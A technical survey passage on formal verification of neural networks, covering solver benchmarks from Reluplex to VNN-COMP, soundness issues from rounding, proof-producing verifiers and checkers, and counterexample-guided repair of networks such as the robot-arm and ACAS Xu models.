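The robot-arm network of 2010 had 25 parameters (the weights and biases set during training). The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because the time a query takes also depends on the activation function, how far the inputs can vary, and how close the bound is to the network's actual output limit. On some networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters, the best tools still leave many queries unanswered.

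### The first solver comparisons

After the robot-arm study, which used only HySAT, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) evaluated the leading SMT solvers of the time on similar small networks. A first comparison in 2011 used queries with only linear constraints and logical connectives, which SMT solvers handle best, but these queries were still hard enough to limit verification in practice.

Katz and colleagues later put the limit of such tools at a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. That limit is rough, since the width of the boxes alone could change HySAT's running time on the three-neuron network from under a second to more than a day.

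### Ten properties of the aircraft networks

Reluplex raised the limit to 300 ReLU neurons in 2017. This is the size of each of the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system recommends the option with the lowest score. Engineers developed the networks to replace a look-up table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of parameters.

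Reluplex answered seven of the eight simple queries in under 10 seconds and the other in 93 seconds. Among the general-purpose SMT solvers, Yices answered only two, in 1 and 37 seconds, MathSAT answered the same two in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none. Every query had a solution, so the comparison tested how well the tools find violations, not how well they prove bounds. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of built-in support for ReLUs and their use of exact fractions, which usually makes arithmetic at least ten times slower.

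Reluplex then checked ten realistic properties. The first is an output bound on a single score, and most of the others compare scores.

| Property | Networks | Result | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 2.7 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 38 minutes |
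| 3. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 11 minutes |
| 4. The same, in a second set of conditions | 42 | All proved | 5 minutes |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
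| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 queries, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. The 166 answers took about ten days of computing. The developers judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

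These networks are all the same size, yet the average time for a proof ranged from five minutes for property 4 to 50 hours for property 6. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on property 7 partly to its large input region. The number of case splits was far below the theoretical maximum. Reluplex needed about 37,000 per network to prove property 1.

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, still uses these networks and properties, so its results can be compared directly with Reluplex's. It checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each answered all 186. These include the five queries on which Reluplex timed out. For property 6,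 the time fell from 50 hours to less than two minutes, which is more than 1,500 times faster. Faster computers probably explain only a small part of this. One of the tools, nnenum, did not use a graphics processor.

### General-purpose solvers in 2023

General-purpose SMT solvers have also improved, but mainly on ReLU networks. By 2023, MathSAT could solve 29 of 30 queries about small ReLU networks within an hour each, and CVC5, Z3 and Yices2 could each solve at least 26. Each query tested whether a limited change in the inputs could move an output by more than a permitted amount. The networks predicted two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine other measurements. They had one or two hidden layers, such as one of 64 neurons or two of 32 and 16.

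The same tests included 60 queries about sigmoid and tanh networks, written with the exponential function. Z3 and Yices2 could not read these, and CVC5 solved none within the hour. MathSAT solved some but was reliable only on the two smallest designs, one with a single layer of 16 neurons and the other with two layers of 16 and 8.

A standard SMT solver working with the exact sigmoid was still limited to about 20 neurons, much like the tools of 2012. Solvers designed for nonlinear functions can handle larger networks. With a four-hour limit, iSAT had already proved the train-braking property for sigmoid networks with 200 hidden neurons, although these had only three inputs.

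### What the leading tools can verify

VNN-COMP is the best evidence of the current limit because the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. They allow at most six hours in total for each benchmark, a set of related queries, so most queries have a limit of 20 seconds to a few minutes. A tool that doesn't answer a query within that limit might still solve it in a day.

The team behind α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2026. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reported the fourth of these wins. In 2025, α,β-CROWN answered 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main part of the competition. This table shows its results on seven benchmarks from that year, including two from the additional part.

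| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Generating road images and estimating distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | At most 17 minutes on average | 21 of 21 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
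| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | At most 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16, the network for large photographs, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but α,β-CROWN answered every query about it. One reason is that some VGG-16 queries let only one pixel change, while others let all of them change. Another is that the designers of the transformer benchmark removed queries that basic bound propagation could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample. Even so, the transformers had only two or three layers and three attention heads, and each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its full range. Transformers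 are difficult partly because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks.

The sentence-classification result provides little evidence about whether solvers can verify language models. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes this list as input. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

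Counting answers can also hide how few are proofs. One benchmark uses networks with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLU neurons, nearly six times as many neurons as an aircraft network. α,β-CROWN answered 153 of the 180 queries, but 131 of the answers were counterexamples. It proved only 22 of the remaining 49 properties. On networks that recognise traffic signs, it found counterexamples for 43 of 45 queries and proved neither of the other two properties.

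NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries about photographs in 100 classes, well above α,β-CROWN's total. But the organisers counted 19 of these results as wrong when they allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding in counterexamples. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its total is not a reliable measure of what tools can prove.

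The main part of the 2026 round had 3,373 queries, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network was still VGG-16, which entered the competition in 2022, although the competition has added more varied tasks since then.

### What SMT solvers still contribute

General-purpose SMT solvers no longer enter the competition, but the SMT approach to search still does well there. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses from conflicts, came second in 2025 with 2,437 answers. It matched α,β-CROWN on the aircraft networks but fell behind on photographs, with 153 answers against 175 on the set with 200 classes. Its developers say that, unlike many competitors, it needs no adjustment for each benchmark.

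NeuralSAT fell to fourth place in 2026. The two competition reports list the same version of its code, so if the 2026 entry is correct, the tool itself had not changed. It shares much of its technology with the winner, since both use over-approximations and a graphics processor to bound the network. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with fast linear bounds.

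SMT has had a more lasting influence on how engineers write the queries. The competition's first standard format, VNN-LIB 1.0, was a subset of SMT-LIB, and its files describe violations, as the 2010 queries did. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has its own grammar and supports nonlinear operations and queries about several networks at once.

### Undecided neurons, input width and training

The difficulty of a ReLU query depends more directly on the number of undecided neurons than on the total number of neurons, because only undecided ones add approximation error or require case splits.

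It is possible to add undecided neurons without changing what a network computes. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation y lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always active and outputs y. Two neurons can replace it:

y = 2 + ReLU(y − 2) − ReLU(2 − y)

Both new pre-activations range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are undecided. At y = 2, the triangle approximation lets each activation reach 0.5. The model's output can then be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, although the real output is exactly 2.

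The tool Relusplitter uses this idea to make existing queries harder. Its 2025 benchmark contained original and modified versions of queries about aircraft networks and image classifiers. α,β-CROWN answered 171 of the 220 queries, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. Since nnenum had answered every query in the ordinary aircraft benchmark, the extra undecided neurons probably explain much of its low score, though the image classifiers may also have been harder from the start.

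Widening the input region usually makes more neurons undecided. In the 2023 solver tests, queries that allowed larger input changes were generally much harder for all four solvers, as they had been for Planet.

The number of inputs also matters, because a verifier can divide the input box into smaller boxes in which fewer neurons are undecided. Halving the range of every input produces 32 boxes for an aircraft network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² boxes for a small photograph. In 2025, five of the seven tools answered every query about a set of networks with up to 67 million parameters. Those networks had only two inputs, which helps explain the result, and many of their weights were zero.

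How a network was trained can matter more than the width of the region. Certified training makes it easier for a verifier to prove that small input changes won't alter a network's answer. The 2026 report gives results for four networks trained this way, which classify small photographs into ten classes. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for all permitted changes | Timed out |
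|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 132 |

Queries on the networks checked for the larger change timed out less often, although a wider region normally makes a query harder. This is partly because these networks misclassify more images to begin with, and a misclassified image is an immediate counterexample. But even among the images that the standard networks classify correctly, the share of timeouts falls from 7.9% to 2.3%, probably because training for a larger change leaves fewer neurons undecided. That training also makes the networks much less accurate.

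With two further networks included, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out, using about 35 days of computing. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, because a better network has limited practical value if nobody can prove its guarantees in a reasonable time.

### Depth and precision

Deeper networks are harder to verify because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. However, the 2023 tests did not show whether the number of layers matters more than the number of neurons. All four solvers timed out on a query about a network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons, while two of them answered a query about a network with a single layer of 64. In another pair of queries, though, a single layer of 32 was harder than two layers of 16 and 8.

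The robot-arm study showed that the precision a proof requires depends on the gap between the bound and the network's real limit. An engineer who can accept a slightly wider output range may therefore be able to verify the same network with much less computation.

### Why NP-completeness does not predict the time

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone supplies the right case for every neuron, because a single linear program can then check it. It also means that every other problem whose solutions are easy to confirm can be rewritten as a query about a ReLU network.

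A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. A network can represent each variable as an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", one neuron computes

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

This is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

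The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the formula. To exclude them, the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values. The query is whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that quickly answered every ReLU query would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known method does that.

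The competition includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas in a similar way, with between 2 and 100 variables. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each answered all 100 queries correctly in 2025. PyRAT answered 59 and nnenum 44.

NP-completeness describes the hardest queries as networks grow, so it can't predict how long a particular query will take. Clause learning or tight bounds may rule out most combinations after a few steps, as they evidently did for these formulas. Bounding the network once and counting the undecided neurons gives a better early indication. If only a few are undecided, even a very large network may be easy to verify.

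## When a solver's answer can be trusted

If a solver wrongly answers "proved", an unsafe network can be put into use, which is worse than the time an engineer wastes on a wrong "violated". A wrong "proved" is also harder to notice because solvers usually supply no evidence for that answer, whereas a "violated" answer comes with an input that anyone can test.

### Checking a reported violation

An engineer who receives a counterexample should check that the input lies inside the allowed region and that the real network's output for that input breaks the bound. This takes one run of the network, ideally in the program that will be deployed.

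A solver can fail this check even if its code has no bugs. Bunel and colleagues found that several mixed-integer versions of their 500 vehicle-collision queries produced false counterexamples, and traced these to the large constants in the encoding. An optimiser treats a variable as an integer if its value is close enough to an integer. Suppose it accepts δ = 0.00001 as 0, which marks a neuron as inactive. If the large constant M is 1,000, the constraint z ≤ M · δ then allows the neuron's output z to be 0.01 instead of 0, and weights in later layers can amplify this error.

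The faulty versions stopped as soon as they found an output of zero. Zero is the exact boundary of a violation, so even a tiny error could make a safe input look like a counterexample. Another version kept lowering the output until it was negative, and it answered all 500 queries correctly.

### Answers between "proved" and "violated"

Some solvers return an answer that is neither a proof nor a counterexample. iSAT's candidate solution, for example, is a set of intervals that may not contain a real solution. Testing only the intervals' midpoints can miss a violation, as it did in NeVer.

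A more thorough check uses interval arithmetic to compute the network's output range over the whole candidate box. If the entire range breaks the bound, every input in the box is a counterexample. If the entire range satisfies the bound, the box contains no counterexamples, but the engineer still has to check the rest of the input region. If only part of the range breaks the bound, the engineer can divide the box and check each piece.

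If a solver enforces constraints only up to a tolerance, an UNSAT answer still proves the bound, because loosening the constraints can only add solutions. A SAT answer may depend on the loosening, so the engineer should run the network on the input the solver returns and, if the output is within the bound, try a smaller tolerance.

Branch and bound can also end without settling whether the bound holds. Some versions stop when their upper and lower limits on the network's largest output are close enough. If the required maximum h lies between the two limits, the solver has neither proved the bound nor found a violation.

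### Rounding errors inside the solver

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so subtracting 2⁵³ from the result gives 0 instead of 1. A solver that makes such an error could discard a branch that contains a real counterexample.

Exact fractions would avoid this, but Katz and colleagues considered them too slow for Reluplex, which can need millions of pivots on a large network. Reluplex therefore used double precision and checked its accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots:

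1. It put the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations and calculated what each basic variable should be.
2. It added up the differences between these results and the values it was using.
3. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the current equations from the original ones with a short series of pivots, which introduced less error than the long series it had followed.

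Most of the experiments needed no more than two rebuilds of the equations, but Katz and colleagues wrote that the technique "does not guarantee soundness". The solver may discard a branch because of an error it has not yet measured, and rebuilding the equations does not restore the branch. An error below 10⁻⁶ can also matter if the network's largest output is very close to the bound.

iSAT avoids this problem by always rounding its limits outwards, and some verifiers based on bound propagation do the same. This protects the proof from rounding errors in the solver, but not from programming mistakes.

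### Rounding errors in the deployed network

Solvers usually prove bounds for a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating point and rounds after almost every operation, so the bounds may not hold for it. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not solve this problem, because the deployed network still rounds.

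The order of operations also affects the result. In the double-precision example above, subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives the correct answer. A neuron adds many products, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order from one run to the next. The same weights and input can therefore give slightly different outputs, and a bound that holds for the real-number network may fail when the network runs.

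*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) investigated how large the problem is for ordinary networks. It tested a verifier that certifies that no image within a given distance of the original will change the network's answer. Like Zakrzewski's early method, the verifier relies on a limit on how fast the network's output can change. The verifier calculates exactly, and its developers had formally verified the program, but the networks ran in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits.

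Murray found false certificates for all three image networks in the study, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the ordinary test images found no violations of the certificates people would use in practice, which covered distances from 0.141 to 0.3. When the same networks ran in half precision, which keeps about three significant digits, false certificates appeared at distances of up to 0.009.

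For normally trained networks, rounding seems to matter mainly when the output is very close to the bound or the program uses low precision. But Murray and *No Soundness in the Real World* both show that someone who controls the weights can make its effect much larger, so a proof about a network from an untrusted source needs more caution.

Adding a limit on the rounding error to the proven bound gives a bound that holds for the program. If a solver proves that the robot-arm network's output stays within ±0.575 metres in real-number arithmetic, and rounding can never move the program's output by more than 0.001 metres, the program's output stays within ±0.576 metres. The rounding limit has to hold for every input in the region, not just the ones tested.

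Murray calculates such a limit layer by layer and adds it to the margin that each certificate requires. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false, and it took milliseconds per image. It lost few certificates except on a network for small colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. The method covers ReLU networks but not sigmoid or tanh networks, because computing those functions introduces additional rounding errors.

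### When verifiers disagree

Programming mistakes can also produce wrong answers. In the 2021 verification competition, tools disagreed on several queries, and some returned counterexamples that were not real. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) investigated four of the tools involved: Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum.

When one verifier returns SAT and another returns UNSAT, running the real network on the counterexample usually shows which is wrong. If the output violates the bound, the UNSAT answer is wrong. If it doesn't, the verifier that returned SAT made a mistake, but the UNSAT answer could still be wrong.

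Finding the mistake in the verifier's code is difficult when the network has thousands of neurons. DelBugV therefore shrinks the network while checking that the faulty verifier still gives a wrong answer. One way it does this is to fix each ReLU in a layer as active or inactive, matching its state on the counterexample. The layer then becomes linear, and DelBugV can merge it with the next one. In tests, DelBugV shrank the networks by 96.8% on average.

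Running a second verifier is a useful check, but both verifiers can give the same wrong answer, especially if they share libraries or methods. To trust an UNSAT answer, an engineer needs evidence that does not depend on the verifier's code.

### A proof that another program can check

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way for a verifier to record a proof of its answer as it searches. A separate, much simpler program then checks the proof.

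The proof has the same tree structure as the search. Each time the verifier splits on a neuron, the proof divides into two branches, and each branch ends with a certificate showing that its linear constraints contradict one another. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons with pre-activations x and −x, and the output

v = 2z₁ + z₂

The output never exceeds 2, and the engineer wants to prove that it stays at or below 2.5. The verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is active, x is at least 0 and z₁ equals x. The second neuron is then inactive, so z₂ is 0. A violation in this branch would have to satisfy:

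- v − 2z₁ − z₂ = 0
- z₁ − x = 0
- x ≤ 1, z₂ ≤ 0 and v > 2.5

The certificate is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Here they are 1 and 2. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives

v − z₂ − 2x = 0

But the limits on the variables make the left side greater than 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5, so it cannot equal 0, and this branch contains no violation.

If the first neuron is inactive, z₁ is 0. The output equation alone rules out this branch, so its multiplier is 1 and the other equations' multipliers are 0. Since z₂ is at most 1, v − 2z₁ − z₂ is greater than 1.5 and again cannot equal 0. Both branches are impossible, which proves the bound.

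By the Farkas lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The verifier can get them from the linear programming solver that found the contradiction.

The limit z₂ ≤ 0 in the active branch needs separate justification because it depends on the ReLU as well as on linear equations, so the verifier records it as a lemma. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), each lemma contains the limit that led to it, the multipliers that prove that limit, and the new limit. In this example, the checker confirms that −x is at most 0 and then applies the rule that a ReLU outputs 0 when its input is at most 0.

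The checker has to confirm that each split covers both cases, that each lemma follows, and that each weighted sum gives a contradiction. It does not need to check how the verifier found the multipliers for those sums. The calculations require no division, which makes them less sensitive to rounding. If the checker uses exact fractions, it may reject a proof because of a rounding error in the verifier, but it will not accept an invalid one.

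A bound may still hold when its proof is rejected, because the verifier may have reached the right answer with faulty multipliers. In that case, an exact SMT solver may be able to supply a new proof for the affected branch, which the engineer can insert into the tree.

### The size and cost of proofs

Verifiers derive many limits that turn out to be unnecessary, and recording a lemma for each one makes the proof very large. For the aircraft networks, an average proof from Marabou contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to shorten such proofs.

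One method starts with the certificate at the end of a branch, finds every lemma it depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and deletes the rest. In the example above, the verifier might have recorded a lemma stating that the second neuron is active whenever the first is inactive. The certificate for that branch does not use this lemma, so the method deletes it.

The other method is to look for contradictions that would hold even with looser bounds. In the inactive branch, the sum stays above 1.5 when z₂ is at most 1. If z₂ could reach 2, the sum would still stay above 0.5 and the contradiction would remain, so a lemma that had lowered the limit from 2 to 1 would be unnecessary.

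The table shows the average effect of using both methods on three sets of queries. All the verification times include recording the proof.

| Queries | Lists of multipliers per proof | Verification time (seconds) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 8 |
| Digit recognition | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

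On the digit networks, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. Minimization made verification 24% slower there, but it reduced the combined time for verification and proof checking by more than a third.

Memory was a bigger problem on the aircraft networks. With 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries when it recorded full proofs. Deleting only the unused lemmas prevented these failures and raised the number of answers from 123 to 151. The other 29 queries timed out. Using both methods gave 148 answers, because the extra analysis also takes time and memory.

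On one aircraft query, some versions ran out of memory and others produced a proof that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou was numerically unstable on this query. Without a checker, the engineer would have received a result of "proved" with no sign of a problem.

Proof-producing solvers are still limited to much smaller networks than the leading verifiers can handle. The study included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou ran reasonably well, and none of them had a network close to the size of VGG-16.

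### Machine-checked proofs about the tools

A proof checker can contain mistakes too, but it is small enough for researchers to verify. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs, written in Imandra, a system that can also prove theorems about programs. The checker's developers used Imandra to prove a version of the Farkas lemma, which establishes that a valid list of multipliers rules out every solution. An engineer who uses this checker no longer has to trust Marabou's search, but still has to trust Imandra and the translation of the network into equations.

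Another approach is to prove that part of the verifier is correct, which avoids checking a new proof for every query. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for VERAPAK, a verifier that divides the input box into smaller boxes and passes them to other tools. If VERAPAK lost one of these boxes, it could report a bound as proved without checking every input. The paper uses the verification language Dafny to prove that the smaller boxes always cover the original box without overlapping, and that the division always ends.

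The search is guaranteed to end because a computer can divide an interval only finitely many times before its end points become neighbouring floating-point numbers. This guarantee has little practical value, since for an interval of width 1 in single precision, the proof allows up to 149 successive halvings for each input, far more than any verifier could complete across a whole box.

The Dafny proof also uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK runs in Python with floating-point numbers, so rounding can leave gaps between boxes. For example, if the published procedure divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ten pieces in double precision, one piece ends at 0.6 and the next begins at 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no double-precision number lies inside it, but the proof does not rule out larger gaps.

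Davis and colleagues therefore tested the Python code on many automatically generated boxes to see whether it satisfied the properties they had proved for the model. Such tests can find mistakes but cannot prove that none remain. The proof also assumes that the tools that check each box are sound, so an error in one of them could produce a false "proved" result. Murray's method has a similar limitation because the Python program that issues the certificates has no machine-checked proof, although the theory does.

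## Repair by retraining on counterexamples

After an engineer confirms a counterexample, the most direct way to repair the network is to add the counterexample to the training data, retrain and repeat the check. Pulina and Tacchella built a version of this into NeVer in 2010, and later repair tools use the same loop.

### What counts as a successful repair

Making a network satisfy an output bound is easy. Setting the output neuron's weights to 0 and its bias to a value between l and h makes the network return the same permitted number for every input. That network is useless, so a successful repair has to meet three conditions:

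- A verifier proves the bound for the changed network.
- The network stays about as accurate as before on other inputs.
- The fix works beyond the particular inputs used to make it.

*Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, 2021) describes image classifiers that failed the last condition. After repair, they resisted the adversarial images used to repair them and others generated beforehand, but not the attack in general.

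Point repair guarantees correct outputs on a finite list of inputs, while region repair guarantees them on every input in a region. Retraining alone does not guarantee either. An engineer can confirm a point repair by running the network on each listed input, but confirming a region repair requires a new proof.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, state repair as an optimisation problem. For an output bound, the task is to find weights and biases θ that

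minimise J(θ), subject to ν(x) lying in [l, h] for every x in I

Here J measures lost performance, for example as the error on the training data or the distance from the original weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) instead limits how many weights may change, because a patch must be small enough to keep the rest of the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) valid.

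Repair appears to be harder than verification. A verifier looks for one input that violates the bound, but a repair tool must find weights for which no such input exists. If the changed weights can take only finitely many values, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in that class. Counterexample-guided repair makes the problem manageable by alternating between two simpler tasks. It adjusts the weights to meet the bound on a finite list of inputs, then searches the whole input region for another violation.

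### How NeVer retrains the network

The repair version of NeVer tests the midpoint s of each counterexample as before, and still stops with "unsafe" if the network's output ν(s) breaks the bound. If the counterexample is spurious, it now changes the network as well as the boxes:

1. It adds s to the training data, with ν(s) as the correct answer.
2. It trains a new network on the enlarged data, narrows the boxes and checks again.

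This procedure retrains the network only on inputs whose outputs were within the bound, and it stops the repair as soon as it finds a real violation.

Pulina and Tacchella expected such inputs to help because they may show where the real network is weak. The boxes describe a network whose neurons respond less precisely than the real ones, so a spurious counterexample is an input for which a loss of precision could push the output out of range.

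The first spurious counterexample in their repair experiment supports this. They were checking the range ±0.575 metres, and the counterexample counted as spurious because the network's output at the midpoint, 0.484 metres, was within that range. But the simulator put the robot's hand at 0.17 metres, so the network was wrong by 31 centimetres, and its output was far outside the ±0.35 metres that the researchers wanted.

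This was probably not a coincidence. Every training example had an output within ±0.35 metres, so a prediction outside that range is likely to be an error in a region of the input box with little data. A solver searching for outputs beyond ±0.575 tends to find those regions.

### Retraining with answers from the simulator

Pulina and Tacchella first tested the idea by hand, using the simulator's outputs instead of the network's. They added the first spurious counterexample to the 141 training examples, trained a new network and looked for the tightest range that NeVer could prove. For comparison, they trained ten more networks, each with one random input and its simulated output in place of the counterexample. They then repeated the experiment, starting from the data that included the first counterexample.

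| Round | Proved range before the round (metres) | After adding a spurious counterexample | After adding a random input (ten networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.575 | ±0.400 | ±0.47 to ±0.60 |
| 2 | ±0.400 | ±0.355 | ±0.40 to ±0.56 |

Adding two examples brought the proved range almost down to the desired ±0.35 metres. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the solver's inputs were no better than random ones, its network would have a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten others in one round and a 1 in 121 chance of doing so twice.

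The comparison does not show that a solver is needed to find useful inputs. Most of the random inputs produced ordinary outputs, so retraining on them had little to correct. A fairer baseline would run the network on thousands of random inputs and add the one with the largest output to the training set. This would take a fraction of a second and might have found the same errors.

The second round also shows that the proved range is unstable. None of the ten random examples improved on ±0.40 metres, and at least one widened the range to ±0.56, even though the simulator supplied its correct output. Retraining adjusts all the weights, so a correct example for one input can raise the output for others. Pulina and Tacchella warn that adding a single example can make a network lose a bound that NeVer had already proved.

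### Retraining with the network's own answers

Engineers often use a network because nobody has a formula or simulator for the right answer. The automated version of the repair therefore uses the network's own output as the label. With the same starting width and refinement rate as before, it gave these results:

| Required range (metres) | Result | Checks | Total time (seconds) | Training time (seconds) | Time in HySAT (seconds) |
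|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | Unsafe | 11 | 9.50 | 7.31 | 1.65 |
| ±0.400 | Unsafe | 7 | 6.74 | 4.68 | 1.81 |
| ±0.425 | Unsafe | 13 | 24.93 | 8.74 | 1.52 |
| ±0.450 | Safe | 3 | 3.11 | 1.92 | 1.10 |

The tightest proved range fell from ±0.575 to ±0.45 metres, which is still about 29% wider than the desired range. The successful run needed only three checks, so it added two examples, the same number as the experiment with the simulator. That experiment used the simulator's answers as labels and reached ±0.355 metres, which suggests that correct labels matter a great deal.

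Training took more time than solving in every run. For ±0.35 metres, the version without repair reached the same "unsafe" verdict in 1.95 seconds, compared with 9.50 seconds with repair. The published figures for ±0.425 metres leave almost 15 seconds unexplained.

It is less clear why the network's own answers should help, because they give the current network no error to correct. They might still train the next network toward a permitted value in a region where it would otherwise have no data. But training a new network can change the proved range on its own, and adding one random example had narrowed it from ±0.575 to ±0.47. Pulina and Tacchella did not compare the automated version with adding random examples, so its gain could come partly from trying several networks and stopping at the first that passed.

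Labelling counterexamples with the network's own outputs can also preserve its mistakes. The automated method would have labelled the first spurious counterexample 0.484 metres instead of 0.17, so the next network would have been trained on a label that was wrong by 31 centimetres.

Pulina and Tacchella also tried repair without refinement, keeping the boxes at p = 0.5. NeVer still proved the bound of ±0.45 metres, but it took 36 checks and 59.12 seconds instead of three checks and 3.11 seconds. It also added 35 examples, about a quarter of the original number. They considered the risk of overfitting high, meaning that the network might match its training examples closely but predict poorly elsewhere.

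All of this evidence comes from one task and a network with three hidden neurons. The researchers did not report the accuracy of the repaired networks, so predictions inside the tighter range may have become less accurate. They also had no theory of why spurious counterexamples help. The study shows that retraining can tighten a provable bound, but not that the method will work on another network.

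### Penalising violations instead of supplying labels

Later tools mostly retrain on real counterexamples, which are inputs the network is known to get wrong. The engineer then has to find the correct output for each one, and *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) points out that this may require collecting new data.

SpecRepair, a tool presented by Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, does not need a correct label. It measures how far an output breaks the requirement and adds a penalty to the usual training error:

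training error + μ₁ × violation₁ + μ₂ × violation₂ + …

Each counterexample has its own violation and its own weight μ. If the robot-arm network outputs 0.484 metres and the limit is 0.35, the violation is 0.134. Once the output falls to 0.35 or below, the violation is 0 and the penalty disappears. Every μ starts at 1, and if a counterexample still breaks the requirement after a round of training, SpecRepair doubles its μ and trains again.

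The penalty discourages forbidden outputs but doesn't specify the correct one. In this example, training could lead to an output of 0.35 metres when the true position is 0.17. SpecRepair uses the original training data to keep the network accurate. If that data is unavailable, it uses random inputs labelled by the original network.

SpecRepair avoids running a verifier in every round. An optimisation program first searches for the input with the largest violation, which is fast but can miss counterexamples. SpecRepair calls a verifier only when this search finds no counterexample. If the verifier finds one, training resumes. According to Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, one verifier call is typically enough.

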